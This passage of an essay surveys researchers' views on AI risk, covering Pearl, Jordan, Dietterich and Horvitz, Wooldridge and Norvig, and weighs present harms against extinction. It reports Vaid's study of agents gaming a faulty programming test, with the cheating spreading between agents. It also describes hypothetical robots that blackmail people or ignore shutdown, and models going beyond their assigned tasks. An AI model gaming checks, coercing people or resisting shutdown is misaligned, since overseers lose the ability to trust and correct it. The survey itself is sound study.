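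In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) defend a position close to Pearl's. They note that the theorem seems to refute the idea that scaling is enough, but concede a loophole when the training data themselves state causal facts. For example, a scientist can learn that air gets colder with altitude by measuring temperatures in many places and fitting a causal model, while a language model can learn it from Wikipedia. In their view, only the scientist understands it, and the language model picks up correlations between causal statements and recites the statements like a parrot, with no guarantee that they are true. They report that the models of the time were weak even at this.

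However, their own definitions make the title hard to defend. They count a model as causal with respect to a question if it gives the right answer about an intervention, no matter where it got the fact. By that standard, a language model that only repeats what it has read is causal about everything it repeats correctly. They need to show that such a model fails on causal systems nobody has described to it, which researchers can test.

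Lampinen, Chan and colleagues ran a test of this kind in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023). They generated many small systems of five linked variables and recorded an expert program working on them. The expert first changed each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used what it found to push a chosen variable as high as possible. A neural network learned to imitate these recordings without ever acting for itself. In every recording, variable D had no effect on variable E, even indirectly.

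Lampinen and colleagues then gave the network new systems in which the strongest route to E ran through D, and let it make its own changes. It experimented, found the link it had never seen, and used it to score close to the maximum. Its choices were much closer to the expert's than to those of strategies based on correlations. The team also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. Given a few worked examples of experiments with explanations, it could apply the method to new cases.

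This result is consistent with the theorem, because the recordings showed interventions and the network could make more of its own. When it could only watch the new systems, it did not have the information it needed. But the result does count against Pearl's claim in 2023 that a system like ChatGPT would have to start from scratch on each new causal problem. A system can learn from books how to investigate causes, and then use what it learned to investigate new ones. However, Lampinen's variables were already defined and the network could change any of them at will, whereas an epidemiologist has to decide what the variables are and can't make people smoke for an experiment.

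In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved that an agent which keeps making near-optimal decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. They showed how to extract the model from the agent's behavior by varying the environment, noting where the agent switches from one choice to another, and calculating the causal probabilities from those points. The proof covers only tasks in which the agent's choice doesn't alter the facts that its payoff depends on, such as betting on the weather.

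Pearl is therefore right, at least for such tasks, that a robust agent needs causal knowledge. But the proof weakens the case for building that knowledge in by hand, since any training that produced such an agent would also have produced the causal model. The proof doesn't show whether more text and practice can produce such an agent, which is an empirical question.

Developers no longer train models on text alone, so what a machine can learn from practice matters. Pearl told Mackenzie that reinforcement learning, which lets a machine act and see the result, reaches "level one and three-fourths." He objected that without a causal model, a machine that has learned the effects of two chess moves can't infer anything about a third move it hasn't tried, or about the effect of doing two things together. His objection fits a machine that only keeps a table of its past results. A neural network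 can generalize to moves it has never tried, so whether it gets them right has to be measured.

Pearl has proposed testing whether an AI system can work as an automated scientist without access to articles on the internet. The system would receive raw data on patients, smoking and cancer, and could request experiments. He thinks today's language models would fail. They probably would, but so would a human scientist who had never read anything. Such a person could learn simple causal facts, as babies learn which toys make a noise, but probably couldn't derive Maxwell's equations. The test suits Pearl's purpose of understanding how minds arrive at causal knowledge. It is less useful for estimating P(AGI by T), because nobody building AGI intends to keep it away from books, and AI agents already run experiments in machine learning.

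Pearl's doubts about language models don't commit him to the view that AGI is far off. On The Peterman Pod, he said he saw no impediment to reaching AGI with a system that combined a language model's skill at finding patterns with the mathematics of interventions and counterfactuals. He and his colleagues have been developing that mathematics since the 1990s, so if he is right, the part that language models lack has already been published.

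### "That horrifying dream"

Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018) reports Pearl's view that causal machines could become moral agents, with free will and a capacity for evil. This did not alarm him much at the time. "I used to feel safe about AI," he told Mackenzie in 2023, explaining that he had thought of intelligent machines as something like teenagers, who think faster than their parents. Although one occasionally turns out to be a Putin, he reasoned, education mostly works.

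By then Pearl had dropped the comparison with teenagers, because these teenagers would be a hundred million times faster than their parents. He named two dangers. The first was that dictators and greedy businesses could already misuse ChatGPT to control people, which he wanted regulation to prevent. The second was AGI, and he said he didn't know how to begin talking about controlling it. He called it a new species that might decide to dominate the world, as *Homo sapiens* had done at the expense of the Neanderthals. This comparison has the same weakness as Russell's comparison with gorillas, since the Neanderthals did not design their successors.

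Pearl was torn about what to hope for. He complained that ChatGPT had drawn money and talent away from the right way of doing AI, but when Mackenzie suggested that this might be a good thing, he replied, "Maybe it's a blessing that ChatGPT is so stupid."

In 2026, on the podcast Making Sense, Sam Harris asked Pearl whether an AGI, whatever its technical basis, might repeatedly improve itself and escape its makers' control. "I don't see any computational impediments to that horrifying dream," Pearl replied. He said it was definitely possible for a system to take over and endanger humanity, and that he could not imagine a design that would guarantee its alignment with human survival. He is continuing his own research anyway because he wants to understand how people think.

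Pearl gives no probability of AI catastrophe. In their conversation, Harris said that company leaders such as Altman put it at 20%. Pearl replied that nobody who says 20% or 5% can justify the number, because there is no technical instrument for predicting whether people could control an AGI. He does claim that no theoretical obstacle prevents machines from becoming a dominating species. That rules out an estimate of zero but very little else, because something can be theoretically possible and still extremely unlikely.

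In both podcasts, Pearl made versions of an argument that the danger is more than a bare possibility. An intelligent system has to explore its surroundings, as a baby in a crib does when it shakes one toy after another. He thinks babies do this because they are restless until they feel in control. A robot with the same urge would find that its surroundings include people, who keep doing things it hasn't authorized. It might try to control them too, for instance by blackmailing them with what it knows. Engineers could leave the urge out, but Pearl believes the result would not be AGI. He compares such a machine to a monkey that works for bananas and never wonders how they grow.

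The machine Pearl describes wants control for its own sake, unlike Russell's coffee-fetching robot, which resists people only so that it can fetch the coffee. Harris described Russell's remedy, which is to build a machine that stays uncertain about what people want. Pearl called it "a nice frame" but saw nothing to stop the new species from bypassing it.

Russell answers that a machine in an assistance game is also curious, but only for the sake of helping people, and blackmailing them would defeat that aim. Pearl's argument works only if general intelligence requires an urge for control that serves no other goal. His evidence from babies and monkeys shows how evolution produced curiosity, but it doesn't show that engineers have to produce it the same way. Carey's result better supports Pearl's doubt about guarantees, because a machine with the wrong model of human preferences could ignore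 a shutdown command without any urge to dominate.

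## Michael I. Jordan and other statistical learning researchers on extinction talk

Pearl takes the idea of machines dominating people seriously and calls it horrifying, but Michael I. Jordan thinks it should not guide research or public debate at all. For reasons drawn from statistics and economics, he thinks people who talk about AGI have chosen the wrong thing to build and therefore worry about the wrong dangers.

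### Intelligence as a property of groups

In *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet* (2018), Jordan separated three projects that people lump together as AI. Human-imitative AI tries to reproduce the abilities of one person. Intelligence augmentation extends what people can do, as a search engine extends memory. Intelligent infrastructure is a network of computers, data and physical equipment that people live and work within, such as the system that delivers a retailer's goods. Jordan argued that imitating people successfully would not solve the problems of the other two. Even a perfect imitation of a person could not run a supply chain for billions of products, because no person can. In *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article* (2019), Barbara Grosz backed his call for a new engineering discipline whose systems "work as claimed."

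In *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (2025), Jordan argues that human intelligence is largely social. Someone who consults a language model is drawing on the huge number of people who wrote its training text, so Jordan finds it as reasonable to compare the model to a culture as to a person. He compares the larger systems now emerging to markets, which can reduce everyone's uncertainty without making any individual smarter. A person foraging for fruit may find none on a given day, but once a town has a fruit market, a baker can rely on it and open a pastry shop.

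### Where Jordan expects systems to fail

Jordan's best-known example of a dangerous system, from the 2018 essay, comes from his wife's pregnancy. An ultrasound showed white spots around the heart of the fetus, and a geneticist told the couple that the risk of Down syndrome was now 1 in 20. Amniocentesis would show whether the fetus had the condition, but about one procedure in 300 killed the fetus. Jordan found that the risk figure came from a study British researchers had done a decade earlier on a machine with lower resolution. He suspected that the newer machine was showing noise that the old one could not pick up. The geneticist replied that this would explain why diagnoses had risen a few years before, when the new machine arrived. The couple declined the procedure and had a healthy daughter.

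Some invented numbers show how large such an error can be. Suppose 100 in 40,000 fetuses have Down syndrome, and the new machine adds meaningless spots to 5% of the scans that would otherwise be clear.

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with spots, Down syndrome | 21 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| Scans with spots, no Down syndrome | 399 of 39,900 | 2,374 of 39,900 |
| Risk of Down syndrome given spots | 1 in 20 | 1 in 96 |
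| Deaths if everyone with spots has the procedure | 1 or 2 | 8 |

A doctor who keeps quoting 1 in 20 overstates the risk almost fivefold, even though the scans are sharper than before and the arithmetic is correct. The error is using a number from one setting in another without a record of where it came from.

Modern AI can produce the same false confidence on a larger scale. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins. Jordan's group used these predictions to test whether an unusual kind of protein tends to be active in cells, and got a badly wrong estimate with a tiny margin of error. AlphaFold is accurate overall, but its training data probably contained few proteins of that kind. The group's remedy, prediction-powered inference, uses a small number of real measurements to correct the predictions.

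Suppose the model predicts that 40% of the 200 million proteins have some property. If we treat the predictions as data, the margin of error is less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Then a laboratory measures 500 of the proteins and finds that the model wrongly predicted the property in 8% of them and missed it in 2%. The model's figure is therefore about 6 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 34%, give or take 2.7 points. The 500 measurements alone would have given a margin of 4.2 points, so the predictions still make the estimate more precise.

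Jordan's other concern is incentives. A drug regulator has to rely on companies that know more about their products than it does. If its test wrongly approves 5% of useless drugs, entering a drug costs $10 million, and an approved drug earns $1 billion, then a useless drug brings in 0.05 × $1 billion − $10 million, or $40 million on average, so companies will submit drugs they know to be worthless. If an approved drug earned only $100 million, companies would lose an average of $5 million on each useless drug and would stop submitting them. The public ends up with far more useless drugs in the first case, even though the test's error rate is the same.

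Jordan and his colleagues design contracts that keep companies from submitting products they expect to fail. The company in effect bets on the evidence, on terms that give it no expected profit if the product is worthless. The same reasoning applies to safety tests for AI. A developer with billions of dollars at stake has a strong incentive to submit a model it has doubts about if the test sometimes passes unsafe models and failing it costs little.

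These are failures of design, and Jordan has long thought they could be severe. In IEEE Spectrum's *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data*, an interview from before the chatbot era, he warned of "catastrophes of analysis" comparable to bridges collapsing across a country. Such failures belong in P(catastrophe given no AGI), though most would be too small or scattered to count as a catastrophe.

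### What he says about AGI and extinction

In July 2023 Jordan dismissed the idea of smart machines killing all humans as science fiction, according to CGTN's *Expert* (2023). He used the same phrase about the views of Hinton and Russell in May 2026, on Machine Learning Street Talk's *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (2026). There he called AGI "a PR term" and said he did not expect robots to take over. He worries more about the relationship between labor and capital. He said of the prospect that artificial brains might be fused into something of incalculable power, "Whether it's even true or not, it's worth not even thinking about it."

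The uproar over Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic has not changed Jordan's mind. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview for the French newspaper *Libération*, Cerf (2026) suggested that Jordan considers superintelligence an absurd concept. Jordan replied that it is "not absurd" but "a science-fiction term." He does not object to people discussing it as science fiction, but he calls it "very, very harmful" as the dominant discourse, for technology, young people and the mindset of whole countries. He also described the young employees of AI companies as naive, said that many of them are not really engineers, and suggested that those who resign know it will bring them attention. Jordan made his case again on November 30 in Schrepel's *Michael I. Jordan on AI’s Knowledge Problem*, which introduces him as someone who has told the field for ten years that it is looking at the wrong thing.

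He doesn't give a probability in any of these statements. His remarks about Coxon's colleagues concern their motives, and would not be evidence about the risk even if they were accurate. They also don't fit Russell or Hinton, who are both several decades older than the companies' typical staff.

### Ill-defined, far off, or harmful to discuss

Jordan claims that AGI is ill-defined, that it is far off and that talking about it does harm. These claims are easy to confuse, but each could be true without the others, and none implies that the risk is small.

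Jordan is right that AGI is ill-defined. This makes surveys and forecasts about it hard to interpret, as with the AAAI's question about scaling. But economists have no agreed definition of a financial crisis either, and financial crises still happen. People who worry about AI can instead describe what a system would be able to do, as Cappelen and colleagues do.

The claim that AGI is far off has held up worst. In 2018 Jordan wrote that the field was very far from imitating human intelligence, and The Institute (2021), a publication of the engineering society IEEE, quotes him as saying that computers would not match people's abstract reasoning about real-world situations "for the foreseeable future." He named no year, so no result can strictly disprove the claim, but the mathematical results of 2026 required a great deal of abstract reasoning. Jordan can still argue that the claim holds for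 "real-world situations," which is a much narrower position than his original one, and METR's finding that models do worse on tasks requiring judgment gives him some support.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, shares Jordan's doubts. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he writes that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible. As the title indicates, he thinks the attempt can be harmful even if it never succeeds. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021), which Jordan co-wrote, similarly calls the pursuit of autonomous machines that outperform people "unproductive and dangerous," because it tends to concentrate power in an engineering elite. According to HEC Paris, Jordan said at a Paris conference in February 2025 that the race to build the biggest language model "is going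 to ruin us."

The harm Jordan describes most often is to people in their twenties. On Machine Learning Street Talk, he said their elders are telling them that the technology will either wipe out humanity or leave them nothing to do, which he considers deeply demoralizing. This is plausible, though his only evidence is his impression of young people. Whether the harm is worth accepting depends on the risk. If the chance of extinction were one in a billion, frightening a generation of students would be indefensible, but at 10% it would be well worth it if the warning helped. Jordan declines to consider whether the talk is true, so he can't settle whether it is harmful on balance.

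### Dietterich and Horvitz

Two other machine learning researchers began from worries much like Jordan's and reached a different conclusion about what to study. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University was president of the AAAI when he and a predecessor in that post, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, wrote *Rise of Concerns about AI* (2015). They asked computer scientists to concentrate on five kinds of risk:

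- **Bugs.** Programming errors have already caused deaths in ordinary software, and it is harder to guarantee the behavior of a system that learns.
- **Cyberattacks.** An attacker could alter a system's behavior by tampering with its training data or its stated preferences.
- **Unclear instructions.** They call this the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem. A self-driving car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible might drive at 125 miles per hour.
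- **Shared control.** A person who takes over suddenly from a machine may not understand the situation. Accidents have happened when pilots took over from autopilots.
- **Social and economic effects.** Automation may be widening the gap between economic output and typical wages.

Dietterich and Horvitz's remedy for unclear instructions resembles Russell's assistance game. A system should work out what people intend, and it must recognize when to stop and "ask for directions." In a video about the article, Dietterich said that a medical system has to be ready for a patient with a disease nobody has seen before. He called such "unknown unknowns" the big challenge. Jordan's ultrasound example is a mild case of the same problem.

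They judged the risk of losing control of AI "very small and far in the future" but wanted scientists to keep investigating it. They doubted that a machine could set off an intelligence explosion by redesigning itself, because complexity theory implies limits on what learning and reasoning programs can do, but they allowed that self-improvement might still bring large jumps in ability. They also noted that an autonomous system with access to weapons, financial markets or equipment for synthesizing molecules would not have to be particularly intelligent to be dangerous. This danger does not depend on AGI, so the vagueness of that term is no reason to think there is nothing to fear.

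When asked about autonomous software, Jordan pointed out that aircraft crash much less often than they did in his childhood, and he credited autopilots. Dietterich and Horvitz also use autopilots as an example, but they note that engineers test and validate that software with great care, and that nobody knew how to give similar guarantees for systems that learn. Jordan agrees with them about the state of the science. He writes in his 2025 paper that electrical engineers had Maxwell's equations to guide them, that AI has no equivalent, and that "we are winging it." He means this criticism as a call for better engineering, but it is also a reason not to be confident that powerful systems will stay under control.

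Since 2023, Dietterich and Horvitz have said less about extinction than Jordan has. Dietterich complained in *Scientific American* that surveys about extinction promote the idea of it, which is close to Jordan's view. In *A Moment in Time for AI*, Horvitz (2024) writes that neural networks are gaining abilities faster than scientists are coming to understand the principles behind them. He finds this exciting, but it weakens the support for the 2015 judgment that loss of control was remote, because that judgment relied on what people then understood about the limits of learning programs.

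### Cheating that spreads between agents

None of the five headings covers AI systems that influence one another, and Russell's basic off-switch game has only one robot and one person. Jordan's collectivist view is most valuable for studying such systems, because a group can fail in ways that testing any single member would not reveal.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), for example, Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that every correct solution failed it. Vaid told the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test, for instance by returning the wrong answer that the test required.

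Only 7% of the agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of everyone's previous work, which an automatic check had labeled accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record cheated anyway, because the rejected code still showed them how.

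In another experiment, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbors' work, and planted one cheater in each network. The record had no labels. The share of cheaters was 11% once the first agents had seen the cheat and responded, and 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. That gap may overstate the influence of neighbors, because some problems are probably easier to cheat on, which would raise cheating across a whole network at once. The experiments that changed only the label on a cheat are better evidence of cause and effect.

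The study has other limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, all the tasks were programming problems, and most of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, they all followed the rules.

Even so, the results matter for anyone who relies on AI systems to check one another. Suppose a bad piece of work gets through only if three agents in a row cheat. If each cheats independently 7% of the time, the chance is 0.07³, or about 1 in 2,900. If the second and third agents each copy an accepted cheat 94% of the time, the chance is 0.07 × 0.94², or about 1 in 16. An operator who tested the agents separately would get the first figure and believe the system was almost 200 times safer than it was.

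Jordan could fairly claim this as support. The trouble came from an acceptance rule that rewarded the wrong thing, and Vaid suggests changing the system to accept work only after it passes hidden tests and to let honest agents raise the alarm before acceptance. The timing of the warning made a large difference. After an honest agent's warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one the system had already accepted.

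The same results count against the assumption that a catastrophe would require one superintelligent machine. No agent in the study needed a plan, a desire for power or unusual intelligence for the rule-breaking to spread. Cheating on programming problems is far less serious than mass death. To cause mass death, a group of agents would have to control something dangerous, and the people in charge would have to miss what was happening or be unable to reverse it. Those conditions depend on what companies and governments connect the agents to, and they can arise even if people don't agree on what AGI means.

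## Textbook authors who rank present harms above extinction

Like Jordan, Michael Wooldridge expects AI to do serious harm without superintelligence. Wooldridge, who writes textbooks about groups of interacting programs, mostly warns the public about companies that release unreliable products too early. Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author, also talks mainly about AI that exists now or soon will. But he signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so he evidently doesn't consider that risk negligible.

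### The disaster Wooldridge expects

Wooldridge's popular history of AI, *The Road to Conscious Machines* (2020), has a chapter called "The Singularity Is Bullshit." The singularity is the supposed point at which machines begin making themselves smarter and escape human control. In Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Michael Wooldridge* (2025), Wooldridge calls this scenario "deeply implausible" and complains that it draws attention away from serious debates about AI's real risks.

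He also tells Bi that people take the story seriously because, even if it is improbable, it would be the worst thing ever to happen, and a small probability multiplied by an enormous loss can still be large. He does not say what is wrong with this argument. He thinks the story appeals to a primal fear that a child or a creation will turn on its maker, as in *Frankenstein*. That may explain why the story is popular, but it has no bearing on whether it is true. He also says most people accept that a takeover is not very plausible, but in the survey that Dietterich criticized, half of the AI researchers who answered put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5% or more.

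On February 18, 2026, Wooldridge gave a prize lecture titled "This is not the AI we were promised" at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. People had expected AI to be remorselessly logical, but according to the abstract in the Royal Society's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026), chatbots can't tell what is true, contradict themselves and have no sense of the limits of their knowledge. Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026) reports that he told the audience he was not criticizing AI, which he finds "quite marvellously weird."

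He expects commercial pressure to cause a major AI disaster, according to RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026). It might be a lethal software update for self-driving vehicles or an AI-driven breach of airline systems. He has likened the danger to the 1937 fire on the German airship *Hindenburg*, which killed 36 people, fewer than many shipwrecks, but destroyed public faith in airships.

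The comparison shows how different Wooldridge's worry is from Russell's. To use invented numbers, if a faulty update reached two million cars and caused a fatal crash in one of every thousand, about 2,000 people would die. That would pass the lowest threshold in Tetlock's forecasting project, a thousand deaths, but fall far short of a catastrophe in the formula's sense. Wooldridge fears such an event partly because the public might then reject a useful technology.

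Some of Wooldridge's lecture has dated quickly. He contrasted language models with what he calls algorithmic intelligence, where a computer works out a precise and reliable answer to a well-defined problem. Nine months later, Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis combined the two. He developed it with Claude, and the proof checker Lean verified every line. This weakens Wooldridge's case that truly intelligent machines are far off, but not his prediction of a disaster, because few companies can check a product the way mathematicians check a proof.

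### Norvig and the book he shares with Russell

In 2021 Norvig said that, with good algorithms now available, the more pressing questions in AI were about people. His list, which ArnoldIT's *Stanford Google AI Bond?* (2021) reprints, begins "Exactly what do you want to optimize? Whose interests are you serving?" and goes on to fairness and biased data. Russell also asks the first question, because a powerful machine might destroy whatever its objective leaves out. Norvig's other questions suggest that he was thinking of people whose interests a system fails to serve.

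He gave a fuller account in *AGI Is Here*, a Digital Disruption interview from around the textbook's thirtieth anniversary. He is only somewhat worried about misinformation, because cheap labor already produces plenty of junk and the hard part is spreading it. He also worries about inequality, because digital products cost almost nothing to copy, which concentrates wealth. He expects jobs to change over months or years, whereas the move away from farming took generations.

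Norvig also fears that AI will help small groups do damage that once required a state, which is hardly a present harm. His example is a chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen to kill a billion people. He took some comfort from research suggesting that the necessary knowledge was not readily available, but he could imagine a future model guessing it from general biochemistry. This risk belongs under P(catastrophe given no AGI), at least as most people use the term AGI. But Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, in the sense that chatbots do many things their inventors never planned. By his definition P(AGI by T) is 1, so the disagreement is entirely about what happens after AGI arrives.

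Norvig agreed that he was gently optimistic, but added that there were real dangers and that bad things would happen. One reason for his optimism is that he doesn't believe in a "hard takeoff," in which one team's model doubles its ability in a week, then in a day, then in an hour, and leaves everyone else behind. He notes that the leading groups have stayed roughly level, and he expects AI to improve gradually while people get used to it.

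Parity among companies is good evidence against a runaway winner so far. It is weaker evidence that people will keep control of AI, because several companies could lose control of similar systems at about the same time. Norvig worries that jobs will change too fast for people to adapt, and regulators might have the same trouble. He also says that the success of language models surprised him, which is a reason to allow for more surprises.

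Norvig's views are consistent with his signature, because a person can sign the statement while expecting a good outcome and spending most of their time on something else. The Center for AI Safety advertised him and Russell as the pair who wrote the standard textbook, but they want different things done. Russell wants governments to certify models before they go on sale. Norvig thinks existing law could cover most problems, finds that AI companies take their own policies seriously, and worries that governments move too slowly. He has joined an AI safety board at Underwriters Laboratories, a private body that won public trust in electrical appliances by testing them and labeling the safe ones. He would also consider certifying the engineers who work on the most powerful models. The two men know the same technical material, so they probably disagree because they differ on how fast AI will change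 and how far to trust companies.

### Four reasons for the ranking

People who put present harms first have at least four reasons, and only one of them concerns the probability of extinction.

One reason to rank present harms above extinction is that they are certain. The roboticist Noel Sharkey responded to the 2023 statement in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*. He said that there was no evidence of an existential threat, but a lot of research showing that AI systems in policing, job interviews and airports were inaccurate and prejudiced against people of color. However, the certainty of these harms isn't evidence about the probability of extinction, which could still be a serious risk.

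People also know how to reduce present harms. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* points to rigorous published studies of the harms AI already does, and to possible solutions. An engineer can measure whether a hiring program treats applicants fairly, change it and measure again, but nobody can do that with extinction. That difference affects how much good a year of work will do, but a danger that is hard to reduce can still be likely.

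The argument about probability is that nobody has described a credible way for AI to kill everyone. Nello Cristianini of the University of Bath, who co-wrote a standard textbook on support vector machines (an older method of machine learning), told the Science Media Centre in 2023 that the statement gave no scenario for the deaths of eight billion people. He had worked on the social risks of AI for over ten years, and said that unemployment, misinformation, digital addiction and discrimination would certainly not cause extinction. He thought the statement's writers should explain what would. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) disputes each step of the usual scenario, in which an intelligence explosion produces a superintelligence with lethally wrong goals.

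Cristianini's request is fair, and a vague scenario deserves a lower probability than a detailed one with evidence behind it. But doubting every step doesn't make the risk negligible. Someone who gives each of El Louadi's three steps a 10% chance, given the steps before it, still ends up with a one-in-a-thousand chance of all three. The objection also applies less to misuse, where Norvig's pathogen is a specific route to mass death. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that whatever a rogue AI might do, a "rogue human" with AI is far more likely to do much earlier. If so, people should worry about misuse first, but some misuse could be catastrophic too.

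The remaining reason is that attention and resources are limited. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks, but recommends dealing with more urgent harms first, especially as researchers' resources shrink. Wooldridge's complaint about oxygen is also an argument from scarcity. It would hold even if extinction were fairly likely, provided that the attention extinction receives did little to prevent it.

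### How the ranking can flip

Suppose a government can fund only one of two programs. The first will certainly save 200,000 people from faulty AI in cars and hospitals. The second will lower the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. With 8.2 billion people alive, that saves 82,000 lives on average. If 100 billion more people will be born should humanity survive, and they count as much as people alive today, the second program saves another million lives on average. All these figures are invented except the world's population.

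| Weight of a future person | Weight of an uncertain life saved | Value of the present-harms program | Value of the extinction program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200,000 | 82,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 200,000 | 1,082,000 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 200,000 | 108,200 |

The present-harms program is better if only living people count, but the extinction program is better once a future person counts more than about 12% as much as a living one. Even if future people count fully, the present-harms program is better if the government values a life it might save at less than about 18% of a life it will certainly save. The chance of extinction is the same in all these cases, so two officials could agree about every fact and choose different programs.

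No program can reduce the chance of extinction by more than that chance. If Cristianini's doubts led someone to put it at one in ten million, even a program that removed all of it would be worth only about 11,000 lives, and the present-harms program would be worth more under any of these weights. But Gowers points out that lowering the chance by 0.1% would save more than eight million expected lives. An extinction program with that effect would be worth far more than the present-harms program, even without counting anyone unborn, but it is hard to show that a program would have so large an effect.

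### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Sharkey told the Science Media Centre that looking for risks that might never exist distracts from fundamental problems. The philosopher Carissa Véliz thought it distracted from the erosion of democracy. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute went further and called it a "distraction technique" of the big technology companies. Marcus similarly charged that alarm enriches them. But even if the companies intend to distract people, they may not succeed.

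Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract the public from immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, as a source of immediate social problems or as beneficial, and then said how much various risks worried them. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Whichever headlines they read, people worried more about these immediate harms than about extinction.

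Hoes had no obvious wish to defend warnings about extinction, which she called "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* objects to that phrase but welcomes the finding, and argues that worries about AI usually reinforce one another. Hoes concluded more cautiously in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

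The experiments are good evidence against the claim that reading about extinction makes people care less about other harms, but they can't test whether extinction talk takes up scarce time and money. A participant can report being very worried about everything, but a legislature has only so many days for hearings, and a foundation can't spend the same money on two research projects. A headline in an experiment also differs from years of news coverage, in which editors choose one story over another. To test Wooldridge's complaint, someone would have to track what lawmakers and funders did as attention to extinction rose, and compare that with what they would have done otherwise.

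Warnings about extinction may fail to alarm the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that public concern rises when messages are about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, and that campaigns about existential risk had not produced sustained public action. Norvig thinks AI is in a better position than social media was because people have discussed its safety from the start.

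### Remedies that serve both

A common reply to this dispute is that the same measures often reduce both kinds of risk. Noema's essay argues similarly that work on tangible problems also reduces existential risk, without anyone having to make extinction a global priority. Incident reporting is the clearest example. When Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in July that their models had gone beyond their assigned tasks, security staff learned of a present danger and alignment researchers got evidence about what models do when people aren't watching closely.

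Tests for the two kinds of risk overlap less. A trial of a self-driving car's new software could prevent Wooldridge's disaster, but it would not reveal whether a language model behaves well only when it recognizes a test. Legal liability gives companies a reason to avoid harms they could be made to pay for. It does much less to deter a disaster that would cost more than the company owns, because courts couldn't collect the rest, and nobody could sue after an extinction. If Cristianini is right that discrimination can't lead to extinction, then ending discrimination won't prevent extinction either.

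Sometimes a remedy for one harm worsens another. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against treating AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species and compare it to electricity and the internet. They think keeping powerful models in a few hands would do more harm than good. Norvig's worries conflict in the same way. He once hesitated about models that anyone can download, because nobody can log what a criminal asks them. Restricting them would have hindered someone trying to make a pathogen, but it would also have given a few large companies more of the wealth and power that he thinks are already too concentrated. He now considers the question closed because the models are already available.

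## How doubt about language models leads to opposite conclusions about risk

Gary Marcus and Melanie Mitchell agree that today's language models are well short of general intelligence and will not reach it just by getting bigger. One conclusion people draw from this is that AI is unlikely to wipe out humanity any time soon, because nobody is about to build a machine that could. Another is that AI is already dangerous, because companies are putting systems that don't understand what they are doing into cars, hospitals and armies, and criminals can use the same systems. Mitchell has mostly drawn the first, while Marcus draws both.

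### One premise, two totals

People who share the same doubt can reach different totals with the formula that splits the chance of catastrophe by whether AGI arrives. Suppose Ann and Ben both put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 10%, and the chance that it would cause a catastrophe if it came by then at 10%. They disagree only about the chance of catastrophe without AGI. Ann puts it at 0.1% because she thinks weak systems can do only limited damage. Ben puts it at 5% because he thinks careless companies and malicious people can do a great deal of damage with them.

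| Source of the risk | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives and causes a catastrophe | 10% × 10% = 1% | 10% × 10% = 1% |
| No AGI, but a catastrophe anyway | 90% × 0.1% = 0.09% | 90% × 5% = 4.5% |
| Total | about 1.1% | 5.5% |

AGI accounts for more than nine-tenths of Ann's total risk estimate but less than a fifth of Ben's. If a persuasive article about the limits of language models leads both to cut the chance of AGI to 1%, Ann's total falls to about 0.2%, while Ben's falls only to about 5%. News that AI is overhyped should therefore reassure Ann but have almost no effect on Ben.

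The same person can also reason like Ben about catastrophe and like Ann about extinction, because hardly anyone thinks that weak AI could kill every human being. Marcus does this, which makes his statements look less consistent than they are.

### Marcus on mediocre AI

Marcus, in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (March 2023), made the case for Ben's kind of worry. His view of language models had not changed, though some assumed it had when he surprised people by repeating Hinton's concerns about AI. He feared what he called mediocre AI, meaning unreliable software that huge numbers of people use and that can operate other programs. A start-up had just raised $350 million to let language models do that.

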